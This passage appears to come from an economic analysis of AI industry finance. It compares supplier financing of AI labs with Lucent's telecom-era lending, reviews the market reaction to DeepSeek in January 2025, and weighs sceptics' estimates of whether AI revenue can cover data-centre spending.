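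Suppliers' profits also rise and fall with the value of their stakes in the labs. Amazon raised the value of its private investments by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of Anthropic. The gain was larger than the $8 billion Amazon had invested in Anthropic by the end of 2025, but it brought in no cash. A fall in Anthropic's value would reduce Amazon's profits even if Anthropic paid every cloud bill on time.

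### Lucent and the telecom boom

Makers of telephone and internet equipment used vendor financing in the late 1990s. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. Many of these customers were new carriers with heavy debts and few subscribers.

Winstar, which sold wireless connections to businesses, was one of the largest. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion, and Winstar used much of the money to buy from Lucent. In April 2001 Lucent refused another advance, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy, owing Lucent about $700 million.

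Nvidia's promises are of a similar size relative to its business. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 34 | 463 (latest quarter times four) |
| Loans and guarantees | 8 | 105 (Ohio cap only) |
| As a share of revenue | 24% | 23% |
| The same, including investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | – | up to 31% |

Falling sales hurt Lucent more than its bad loans did. The loans could have caused a one-time loss of about $8 billion at worst. By 2002 Lucent's revenue had fallen to about $12 billion a year, $22 billion less than in 2000, although spinning off its chip business accounted for some of the fall. Even carriers that had never borrowed from Lucent had stopped buying. Nvidia faces a similar danger, since losing a third of its sales would reduce its revenue by about $154 billion a year, well above the cap on the Ohio guarantee.

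But Nvidia could survive a default much more easily than Lucent could. It earns far higher margins, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter. A year of payments at that rate would cover the whole Ohio guarantee. Nvidia's main indirect customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also stronger than Winstar was. Together they had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while Winstar's revenue was below $1 billion a year.

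Carriers also laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and most of it carried no traffic for years, whereas AI companies are short of computing and turn customers away. However, unused fibre kept its value for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. If demand failed now, the buildings and power connections in Ohio would still be useful later, but most of the chips would be out of date.

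The risk is also more concentrated, because the biggest AI contracts rely on two labs, whereas Lucent lent to many carriers. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's findings, says AI investment could soon exceed the pace of the telecom boom. The hyperscalers' strong cash flow limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026.

### Whether suppliers are creating demand or responding to it

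Suppliers have good information about labs. A cloud company can see how much of its computing capacity a lab uses, and a chipmaker knows how long the queue for chips is. Huang argued that labs have customers and revenue but have grown too fast to get the credit they need for their data centres. If he is right, a supplier can safely finance capacity that a bank would refuse to fund because the lab lacks a credit history.

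A chipmaker or cloud company that invests in an AI developer also profits from each sale to it, so its investment is weaker evidence of expected returns than an outsider's. Anthropic's listing provided the stronger evidence, because public investors bought shares at a higher valuation than its suppliers had paid. OpenAI has raised large sums from SoftBank and others but has not yet sold shares to the public.

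Anthropic's prospectus contains more direct evidence against the idea that suppliers created its demand for computing. Parekh reports that Anthropic asked its cloud partners for more capacity than they would provide, and that these partners increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor. Companies that financed Anthropic mainly to inflate their own sales would have had little reason to refuse. This evidence doesn't show whether suppliers created the demand behind OpenAI's orders for capacity in 2028 and later, when computing may no longer be scarce.

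Huang's other defence is that someone else could use the Ohio site if OpenAI left. Cloud companies, businesses and other labs all run Nvidia's chips, so this is plausible if OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic, but much less so if OpenAI fails because demand for AI has fallen everywhere. State of AI makes this objection and adds that no campus of this kind has ever needed a new tenant, so there is no market price to use. Nvidia also hasn't published the guaranteed values, so outsiders can't calculate its likely loss.

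Outside customers paid most of Anthropic's bills in 2026, so "circular" is a poor description of its finances. The term fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI spends far more than its customers pay it, and suppliers promised most of the money in its last funding round.

### If suppliers stopped investing

Anthropic could continue for some time without this support, since its cash and short-term investments are almost three times its compute commitments for the first year. It would lose access to as much as $50 billion that Amazon and Google have conditionally offered, and new capacity would cost more to finance. For example, a company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If lenders charged three percentage points more without the guarantee, the extra interest would be about $1 billion a year,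 or just over 1% of Anthropic's October run-rate revenue.

OpenAI would have to cut back much sooner. With revenue of $40 billion and a gross margin of 30%, it would spend about $28 billion on serving customers in 2026, leaving roughly $22 billion of its planned $50 billion compute budget for research. Its gross profit of $12 billion would cover just over half of this research compute, with nothing left for staff.

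OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Suppliers provided about half of the unconditional money in the March round. If they also provide about half of the $45 billion, their withdrawal would leave a gap of about $23 billion, slightly more than the company's entire estimated research compute budget. OpenAI would protect the computing that serves paying customers, because cutting it would also reduce revenue, so most of the cuts would fall on experiments and training runs.

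The actual cut would probably be smaller, and it wouldn't come all at once. OpenAI could spend the cash it already has, seek money from other investors and renegotiate its orders. The price of computing would also fall if one of the largest buyers needed less. If prices fell by 30%, a research budget of $15 billion would buy slightly more computing than $21 billion did before, but OpenAI would get the lower price only on capacity it hadn't already contracted for.

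Google and Meta, which don't need suppliers' money, would gain from cheaper chips and weaker competitors. Across the industry, training would slow most in 2028 and later, because suppliers' guarantees mainly support data centres that companies haven't built yet.

Suppliers also have reasons not to cut off financing suddenly. When Lucent cut off Winstar, it lost a customer as well as most of its loan. Microsoft and Oracle have much larger contracts with OpenAI and may prefer to let it pay later, or to invest more in it, to keep it in business. That would sustain OpenAI's training budget for longer than revenue from its customers alone could, but it would also increase the suppliers' losses if that revenue never catches up with OpenAI's spending.

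## The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 and how investors responded

Chipmakers and cloud companies finance AI labs because they expect demand for computing to keep growing. In January 2025, many investors began to doubt that it would. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab founded by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, had released a model close to the best American ones and seemed to have trained it for under $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

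### From the V3 report to the sell-off

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024 (DeepSeek, 2026). Its chatbot app followed on 15 January, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) finds that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. R1 was open-weight, and developers paid $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for it, about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview.

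Most of the fall in share prices came a week later. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The next day Nvidia's shares closed at $118.51, down from $142.62 on Friday, according to *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025). Nvidia had about 24.5 billion shares, so its market value fell by about $591 billion. Athrappully reports a loss of $593.7 billion, and *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports $589 billion.

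Investors also sold shares in companies that supply data centres with power and cooling. Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* reported that Siemens Energy, which makes gas turbines and electrical equipment, fell 20%. Meta's shares rose slightly over the same days, even though it was spending heavily on AI. Nvidia's shares rose around 8% on 28 January, recovering about two-fifths of their loss.

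The V3 cost figure had been public for a month by then, and R1 for a week, so the app's sudden popularity probably drew investors' attention to them. As a rough estimate, if investors thought cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, the 17% fall means they had come to see cheap training as about 34 percentage points more likely.

### What the $5.576 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of the final training run by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

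| Stage | Chip-hours, thousands | Cost at $2 an hour, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664 | 5.328 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119 | 0.238 |
| Later training | 5 | 0.010 |
| Total | 2,788 | 5.576 |

DeepSeek finished pretraining in 54 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 weakened to comply with US export rules. It had its own cluster, so the rental price of $2 per chip-hour is an accounting assumption. If each chip cost $30,000, including its share of the servers and networking, the cluster would have cost about $60 million to buy.

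The report states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes staff costs and R1 itself, and the table has no entry for building the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. Taboga cites a later estimate of $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning, which would bring the combined total for V3 and R1 to just under $6 million, still excluding the research behind them.

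The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 cost little to train partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on a similar amount of text, which took about 11 times as much computation.

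Many readers nevertheless took $5.576 million for the cost of building DeepSeek's models. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gives a reported cost of under $6 million for training R1. American labs published no comparable figure, so the obvious comparison was with their total budgets. The choice of comparison makes an enormous difference:

- Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $79 million to $192 million each, which is 14 to 34 times the V3 figure.
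- OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, which is roughly 900 times the V3 figure but includes experiments and many other models.

Final training runs took 10% to 12% of R&D compute at OpenAI and Z.ai. If V3's final run took the same share at DeepSeek, the company's total spending on R&D compute would have been around $50 million, and OpenAI would have spent about 100 times as much. Much of that gap reflects how much research OpenAI chose to do rather than how efficiently it trained a given model.

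Chinese developers had trained models cheaply before R1. UBS pointed out that Yi-34B had cost only $3 million to train in 2023. Investors reacted to R1 because it was both cheap to train and nearly as good as the best models.

### Three readings of cheap training

The simplest interpretation was that AI would need less compute. If a lab could train a leading model for a few million dollars, plans to spend hundreds of billions on data centres were far too large. This view explains why shares in power companies fell along with Nvidia's.

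Others thought the labs were most at risk. If a competitor could match an expensive model within months and give the result away, they reasoned, the original developer would never earn back its investment. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told Fortune (*DeepSeek*, 2025) that companies might stop using OpenAI on a large scale. Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was less worried because he thought the labs' lasting advantage lay in the products they build around their models.

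The optimistic argument is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked Jevons as the sell-off began, though his company had an obvious interest in the argument.

Jevons's effect depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If a task needs a tenth of the computing it used to, total demand for computing doubles when customers run 20 times as many tasks, but halves when they run five times as many.

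Under the earlier rule, a lab should spend a fixed share of its expected gross profit on training. Making training ten times more efficient doesn't change that share, because the lab can spend the same money on a better model. The budget should fall only if cheap training lowers the profit the lab expects, for example because rivals catch up sooner, so the threat to training budgets came more from copying than from efficiency itself.

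| Interpretation | AI investment | Price of AI | Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs less compute | Falls | Falls | Fall |
| Rivals copy leads too quickly | Falls as investors abandon the labs | Falls | Could rise or fall |
| Cheaper AI raises total demand | Rises | Falls | Rise |

All three predict lower prices, so the price cuts that followed don't help to choose between them.

### Investment and chip sales after the shock

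The large technology companies did not cut their capital spending plans. Microsoft and Meta kept to the plans they had announced before the sell-off, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon announced theirs in the first week of February. The capital spending figures below are in billions of dollars and come from the companies' statements and accounts.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025 | Spent in 2025 |
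|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 |
| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | 131 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 72 |
| Microsoft (years to June) | 56 | 80 (AI data centres only) | 88 |

Plans announced within two weeks of the shock are weak evidence, since the companies had ordered much of the equipment long before. All four then spent more than they had planned despite having months to cut back, which is stronger evidence. Their combined spending rose by about 65%, and the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026.

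Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later (Taboga), and reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Computing also became scarcer. In August 2026, the cloud company Nebius said that short-term contracts now cost $40 million to $50 million per megawatt per year (罗, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版深夜上线，多项测试逼近Claude Fable 5*). The prediction that AI would need less compute was wrong, at least over these two years.

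OpenAI and Anthropic had no trouble raising money either, though *Bubble trouble* had suggested they could find it harder. By the end of March 2025, OpenAI had agreed to raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, almost twice its October 2024 valuation, and Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion.

Jevons's argument fits the overall pattern best. Taboga uses estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many different models:

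| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from four US labs, trillion tokens | Share of the four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use grew about 109-fold, and use of the four labs' closed models grew almost 40-fold. But models also became much better, and agents that work through long tasks use far more tokens than chatbots do. Nobody has separated these effects from the effect of lower prices, so the figures are consistent with Jevons's argument but don't prove that lower prices caused the growth.

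The four labs' share barely changed in the first year and then dropped steeply, which partly supports the worry about copying. OpenRouter's data overstates the loss, since its users can switch models easily and many want low prices, while large customers often buy directly from the labs. DeepSeek itself saw the leading closed models pulling away. Its December 2025 paper on V3.2 described a "distinct divergence" between open and closed models, as quoted in Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media*. Rivals have taken a good deal of the growth in AI use, but the leading labs' revenue has still grown enough to attract more investment.

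### What event studies found

Zhao (2026), in *Open-source generative AI and firm value*, measured how shares in American companies that might use DeepSeek's models performed from 21 to 28 January 2025. The paper is an event study, which compares returns around an announcement with normal returns, here those predicted by each share's usual relationship to the wider market. Companies that had discussed generative AI with investors in the previous two years gained 1.2% relative to those that had not.

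In a 2025 draft, Zhao estimated that 733 companies that use AI gained about $200 billion in market value, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. AI providers and hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Investors therefore seem to have expected cheaper AI to move some profit from the companies that supply it to those that use it.

The main weakness is that there was only one event, and it affected every company at once. Other news in the same week could also have moved the shares. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, and Meta raised its spending plans three days later. Both were good news for chip suppliers, so the 4.6% loss may understate DeepSeek's effect.

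Studies of many releases reduce this problem but provide less information about DeepSeek. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases and finds that companies more exposed to AI usually did better than others around those dates. It counts R1's release and the sell-off a week later as separate events, which shows how hard it is to date the news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 releases and finds that long-term US bond yields tended to rise around open-weight releases and fall around closed ones. Its results for technology shares were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

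### Later Chinese releases

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and investors hardly reacted. Weijin (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, says Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% that day. Accounts differ on whether they rose or closed flat, but there was no sell-off.

V4 was less surprising than R1. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged it clearly behind the leading American models and not obviously better than its Chinese rivals. V4's price advantage was also smaller. V4-Pro cost about a third as much as Claude Opus 4.7 for input and a seventh as much for output, whereas R1 had cost a twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview for both. V4-Pro was more expensive than R1, and by August DeepSeek was warning customers of substantial price increases. V4 ran on chips from Huawei, a Chinese competitor of Nvidia, but this threatened Nvidia's sales in China more than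 worldwide demand for computing.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had a much larger effect. Taboga compares the two reactions:

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | not listed | −35.1% |

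Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best models but cost about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gave investors little reason to expect lower demand for chips. It mainly added competition, and the labs selling similar models lost the most. Taboga warns that these are unadjusted price changes. Company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected the July figures.

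### What investors changed their minds about

By 2026 investors no longer assumed that a more efficient model meant lower demand for computing. The calm response to V4 is only weak evidence of this, because V4 offered a much smaller discount than R1 had. The continued investment in data centres and labs is stronger evidence. Investors still worried about AI shares, but for other reasons. In early November 2026, after the US elections, Nvidia's shares fell 9.26% in a day, their worst fall since the DeepSeek shock (Sen, 2026, *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*). They were then lower than at the start of the year, although Nvidia's sales had roughly doubled in twelve months.

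Investment rose, which settles the dispute about whether demand for chips would fall. It does not show that buyers were right to spend so much, because Nvidia's sales measure what customers paid for chips rather than what they earned from them. Each buyer may also be spending mainly to keep up with the others.

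## The case that spending outruns revenue

Sceptics of AI spending make several claims that are easy to confuse. Some say that data centres will never earn back what their owners spent on them. Others say that OpenAI or Anthropic won't be able to pay for the computing it has ordered, or that AI doesn't help customers enough for them to keep paying. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if companies build too many data centres, the owners lose money but labs get cheaper computing. A lab could also go bankrupt even if its customers were happy with its models.

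### Whether data centres can earn back their cost

The best-known calculation is in *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023) by David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn starts with Nvidia's chip sales, then running at $50 billion a year, and doubles them to $100 billion to include the rest of the data centre and its energy. He doubles that to $200 billion, the revenue needed to give the businesses that use the chips a 50% gross margin. Cahn credited the big technology companies with roughly $70 billion of AI revenue, which he considered extremely generous, and still found a gap of more than $125 billion.

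He has repeated the exercise three times, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), in June 2025 and in July 2026. Table amounts are in billions of dollars. The chip sales from 2024 on are calculated backward from his totals, and the last row applies his method to Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026.

| Date | Chip sales, yearly rate | Cost of data centres | Revenue required |
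|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| October 2026 | 430 | 860 | 1,720 |

*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) reaches the same $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026.

Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue that one year's data centres must bring in over their whole life. TechSpot reported it as a yearly requirement, a common mistake. The mistake matters less than it seems, because companies build more data centres every year. If their spending levelled off, the revenue they needed each year would eventually equal Cahn's lifetime figure.

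While spending is still growing, the yearly requirement depends on how long the equipment lasts. The next table spreads each of Cahn's four totals evenly over the equipment's life, starting the year after purchase. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Life of the equipment | Revenue needed in 2026 | Revenue needed in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 547 | 980 |
| 5 years | 328 | 628 |
| 8 years | 205 | 393 |

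OpenAI and Anthropic will together earn about $90 billion in 2026, which is between a sixth and just under half of the required revenue shown in the table. But most AI chips don't serve these two labs. Google and Meta use many of theirs to improve search and advertising, and nobody publishes how much revenue that adds.

Cahn's first doubling is reasonable. Goldman Sachs assumes $80,500 for one of Nvidia's newest chips, including its share of the server, plus $15 million per megawatt for the building and $2.5 million per megawatt for new power supply. At the power use Goldman assumes, the building and power supply add about $63,000 per chip, so the chip and its share of the server make up 56% of the construction cost.

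The second doubling is more open to dispute. With data centres costing $750 billion, the required revenue is about $1.1 trillion at a 30% margin and $2.5 trillion at 70%. In 2023 Cahn left out the cloud companies' margin and noted that including it would raise the total, but by 2026 he was using a single 50% margin to cover both the cloud company and the business selling the AI product. If each took 50%, the required revenue would be $3 trillion.

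*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain, estimates that meeting demand in 2030 would take $500 billion of investment a year. Cloud companies can sustainably invest about 25% of their revenue, so Bain calculates that this investment would require $2 trillion of yearly revenue.

To calculate its $800 billion shortfall, Bain doesn't forecast AI sales. It supposes that companies move all their on-premises computing to the cloud and also spend on it everything AI saves them in sales, marketing, customer support and research, which would supply $1.2 trillion. The calculation has no separate assumption about chip life or profit margin, because the 25% ratio stands in for both. If the ratio were 42%, there would be no shortfall, and at 20% the shortfall would be $1.3 trillion.

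A year later, Bain tripled its estimate. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that Bain now expects investment of $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which requires $6 trillion of annual revenue at the same 25% ratio. The new investment figure is somewhat broader than the old one because it also covers upgrades to existing data centres. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

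| Possible source of revenue in 2031 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | 200 | 400 |
| Business software and services | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Chatbots that replace web search | 100 | 200 |
| Self-driving vehicles and industrial automation | 400 | 400 |
| Simulations and robots | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 2,600 | 3,300 |

Even at the top of every range, $2.7 trillion a year would have to come from products that don't exist yet. Bain says the search figure could be higher, but not by nearly that much. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, accepts that higher productivity alone can't justify the investment.

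JPMorgan's estimate of the revenue needed is much lower. In a November 2025 report that Tom's Hardware quotes, the bank calculated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity". J.P. Morgan Asset Management says this equals $35 a month from every iPhone user.

JPMorgan expected about $5.1 trillion of investment. A 10% return on that is $510 billion a year, which leaves $140 billion of the required revenue for electricity, staff, taxes and new chips. If half of the investment goes on chips and they last five years, replacing them costs another $510 billion a year, and the required revenue rises to about $1.2 trillion. It would be $1.5 trillion if the chips last three years and just under $1 trillion if they last eight. JPMorgan may have treated replacements as a separate investment with its own return, but the owners would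 still have to pay for them.

The estimates can be compared by the yearly revenue they require for each dollar of yearly investment once investment levels off. Bain requires $4, Cahn $2 and JPMorgan about 64 cents. JPMorgan's figure can't be right for an industry that keeps building, because revenue wouldn't cover the year's investment. Bain's is probably too high for AI. According to Zinner, Anthropic came close to breaking even in the first half of 2026 while spending 55% of its revenue on compute. If its suppliers put two-thirds of that money into data centres, investment would equal 37% of Anthropic's revenue. At that ratio, the $6 trillion in revenue that Bain requires would fall to about $4.1 trillion.

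Revenue has grown much faster than the requirement, which is the best reply to these calculations. In June 2024 OpenAI's $3.4 billion of annual revenue was less than 1% of Cahn's total. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run-rate of about $105 billion, or 7%. Cahn now calls Anthropic's growth phenomenal and sees a clearer way for data centres to make money, through AI that writes software. The gap in dollars has still widened every year, because the total is so much larger than revenue.

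The biggest builders can also afford to wait. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan considers the large cloud companies' investment profitable so far. The bank expects their operations to generate over $900 billion of cash in 2027, but it expects them to invest more than $1.1 trillion, so they would need about $200 billion from elsewhere. JPMorgan now expects the world to invest $5.5 trillion through 2030, with $4.1 trillion of it financed by debt. Borrowing has already exceeded the bank's forecast. In June it expected the large cloud companies to issue about $250 billion of bonds in 2026, but they had issued more than $350 billion by early December, according to *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026).

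The data centres that companies bought up to 2025 could plausibly pay for themselves. Over a five-year life, they need about $330 billion a year in revenue, which the industry could reach within a year or two if the labs keep growing at roughly their recent pace. But the data centres planned for 2031 need several trillion dollars a year, and known products would supply only about half of what Bain estimates is needed.

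### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for what they have ordered

In November 2025 the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030 (Lichtenberg 2025, *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*). OpenAI has since made a similar forecast itself, in a July 2026 presentation (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

| | HSBC, November 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
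|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2030 | 213 | 350 |
| Cost of compute to the end of 2030 | 792 | 856 |
| Cash needed | 207 more than it had arranged | 278 from 2026 to 2030 |

The gap HSBC estimates depends heavily on how many users pay. If 20% subscribed instead of 10%, OpenAI would earn another $194 billion, nearly enough to close the gap.

OpenAI expects far more revenue than HSBC did and still expects to use up $278 billion. Its March 2026 funding round supplied $87 billion, or $122 billion if Amazon's conditional money arrives. That leaves OpenAI to find another $156 billion to $191 billion, less whatever cash it held at the start of the year. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that it needs much more outside money, but disagree about whether its prospects justify providing it.

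The $278 billion also depends on revenue growing by 77% a year, from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue instead grew steadily by 56% a year, to HSBC's figure of $213 billion, OpenAI would earn about $230 billion less over those years. If its compute bill stayed the same, it would need around $510 billion.

Some of the news since July has been poor. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink*, reported in October that OpenAI had cut $20 billion from its 2026 revenue forecast. The new forecast can't be far below $36 billion, since OpenAI had already earned about $22 billion by the end of September. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, reported that the company was falling short of its fundraising targets. According to Blakeley, OpenAI had hoped to list its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and raise $30 billion. It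 postponed the listing and is now seeking $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That valuation is still almost 50% higher than in March, so OpenAI could presumably raise more by accepting a lower price.

The writer Ed Zitron has long argued that OpenAI can't survive if it follows anything like its announced plans. In October 2025 he added up the cost of the data centres it had promised and concluded that it needed $400 billion within twelve months. OpenAI raised less than a third of that and carried on, because suppliers and builders borrowed much of the money and much of the construction was due later. His reporting on OpenAI's 2025 accounts has proved more accurate.

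Kahn makes the strongest argument against Anthropic's commitments, that the company must pay for its computing for years while its customers can leave at any time. The payment schedule in Anthropic's prospectus gives a way to estimate how far revenue would have to fall. The company has promised to pay about $452 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. The table assumes that it started with $210 billion in cash, including the proceeds of its listing, and that staff, cloud companies' commissions and other costs take a quarter of its revenue. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

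| Yearly revenue until 2030 | Revenue left for compute, plus cash | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (half the October run-rate) | 338 | −114 |
| 80 (no growth) | 465 | +13 |
| 160 (double) | 720 | +268 |

Anthropic could pay for its spending commitments through 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing. If revenue halved, it would be about $114 billion short. Cancelling the 24% of its commitments that are cancellable or conditional would save about $108 billion and nearly close the gap, assuming those commitments are spread evenly over the years.

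This estimate leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of deals without fixed prices, some of which fall due before 2031. With those deals included, Anthropic would need some growth. It would also have spent almost all of its shareholders' cash by 2031. But a company that can survive four years without growth is not in immediate danger, and one bad year would no longer bankrupt it.

Falling prices could halve Anthropic's revenue even if no customers left. Another 41% fall in the price per token, like the one Ramp's customers saw in 2026, would bring revenue most of the way down to the first row of the table, unless use rose again to make up for it.

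Even if the money for new models ran out, both labs could stop training and keep selling their existing models for more than it costs to run them. But OpenAI would then only roughly break even, provided it could also get out of its contracts for computing it no longer needed. With $36 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 30%, it would have about $11 billion of gross profit. Its costs other than R&D and inference were about $10 billion in 2025 and have presumably grown since.

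### Whether customers get their money's worth

Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, argued in June 2024 that AI was too expensive for what it did. Companies were preparing to spend about $1 trillion on it, and he asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. He said earlier technologies such as online shopping had been cheap from the start, whereas AI seemed to replace low-paid work with costly computing. His team found that AI could update their financial models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

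The cost comparison soon went out of date. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, as Nicolas accepts, a task that cost six times too much in June 2024 would have broken even about nine months later. Covello's question about what AI is worth to customers has stayed relevant longer.

Evidence from individual companies is thin and mostly comes from the companies themselves. JPMorgan is one of the most enthusiastic corporate users of AI. *JPMorgan's AI* reports that the bank spends about $2 billion a year on AI and, by the bank's own count, has gained about $2 billion from lower costs and greater efficiency, roughly recovering what it spent. Its software engineers became 10% more productive, and each member of its operations staff handled 6% more accounts.

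The economist Jason Furman judged in November 2026 that signs of productivity gains from AI across the economy were "debatable and not large". Small gains are consistent with satisfied customers at today's level of spending. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run-rate of about $120 billion in autumn 2026, equal to 0.4% of US output. Even if every customer were American and gained two dollars for each dollar spent, the benefit would be 0.8% of output, which is hard to distinguish from everything else that affects productivity. But small gains aren't consistent with $6 trillion of revenue, a fifth of US output, because customers would pay that much only if they gained even more.

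Customers' behaviour is the best evidence against Covello's view. Tully found that the number of businesses paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 within a year. Existing customers also spent far more. Companies rarely increase their spending that much on a product that doesn't help them, although they may for a while out of fear of falling behind.

How much AI has to do to justify its price depends greatly on the customer. The median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI. If an hour of work costs $50, AI pays for itself by saving each employee about 20 minutes a month. Large companies already spend $1,000 to $3,500 per employee a year on software, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, so AI spending has plenty of room to grow.

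The median business among the 1% that provide most of the two labs' revenue spends about $10,200 per employee a month, which would buy 204 hours of work at $50 an hour. To justify that spending, AI has to do more for each employee than a second full-time worker at that wage would. A software company whose engineers each supervise several AI agents might gain that much. But many of these businesses run on venture capital, so some of their spending is based on their investors' hopes rather than on what AI has already earned them.

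Another version of the argument is that customers are satisfied only because the labs sell below cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* predicted early in 2026 that prices would rise as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public, and said that labs lose money on every complex query. Some flat-fee subscribers surely cost the labs more than they pay. But OpenAI's gross margin is about 30% and Anthropic's is nearly 70%, so neither company loses money on its sales as a whole.

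Bain is more optimistic about customers. It expects companies to keep about $1.1 trillion in new profits from AI's productivity gains over the next decade, on top of what consumers gain from cheaper and better products. The gains measured so far are far too small to confirm this forecast.

### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

| Prediction | Who and when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
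| Companies are building too much chip capacity, and a glut will make computing cheap | Cahn, 2023 | Wrong so far |
| Investors may lose interest unless important uses appear within 18 months | Covello, 2024 | Important uses appeared |
| OpenAI needs $400 billion within a year | Zitron, 2025 | Wrong |
| AI prices will rise as the labs go public | Axios, 2026 | Wrong so far |
| More people will use AI, but revenue will stay small next to investment | Cahn, 2025 | Right |
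| OpenAI will need over $200 billion more by 2030 | HSBC, 2025 | Not yet due, but OpenAI's own forecast is similar |
| Revenue will be $800 billion too low in 2030 | Bain, 2025 | Not yet due |

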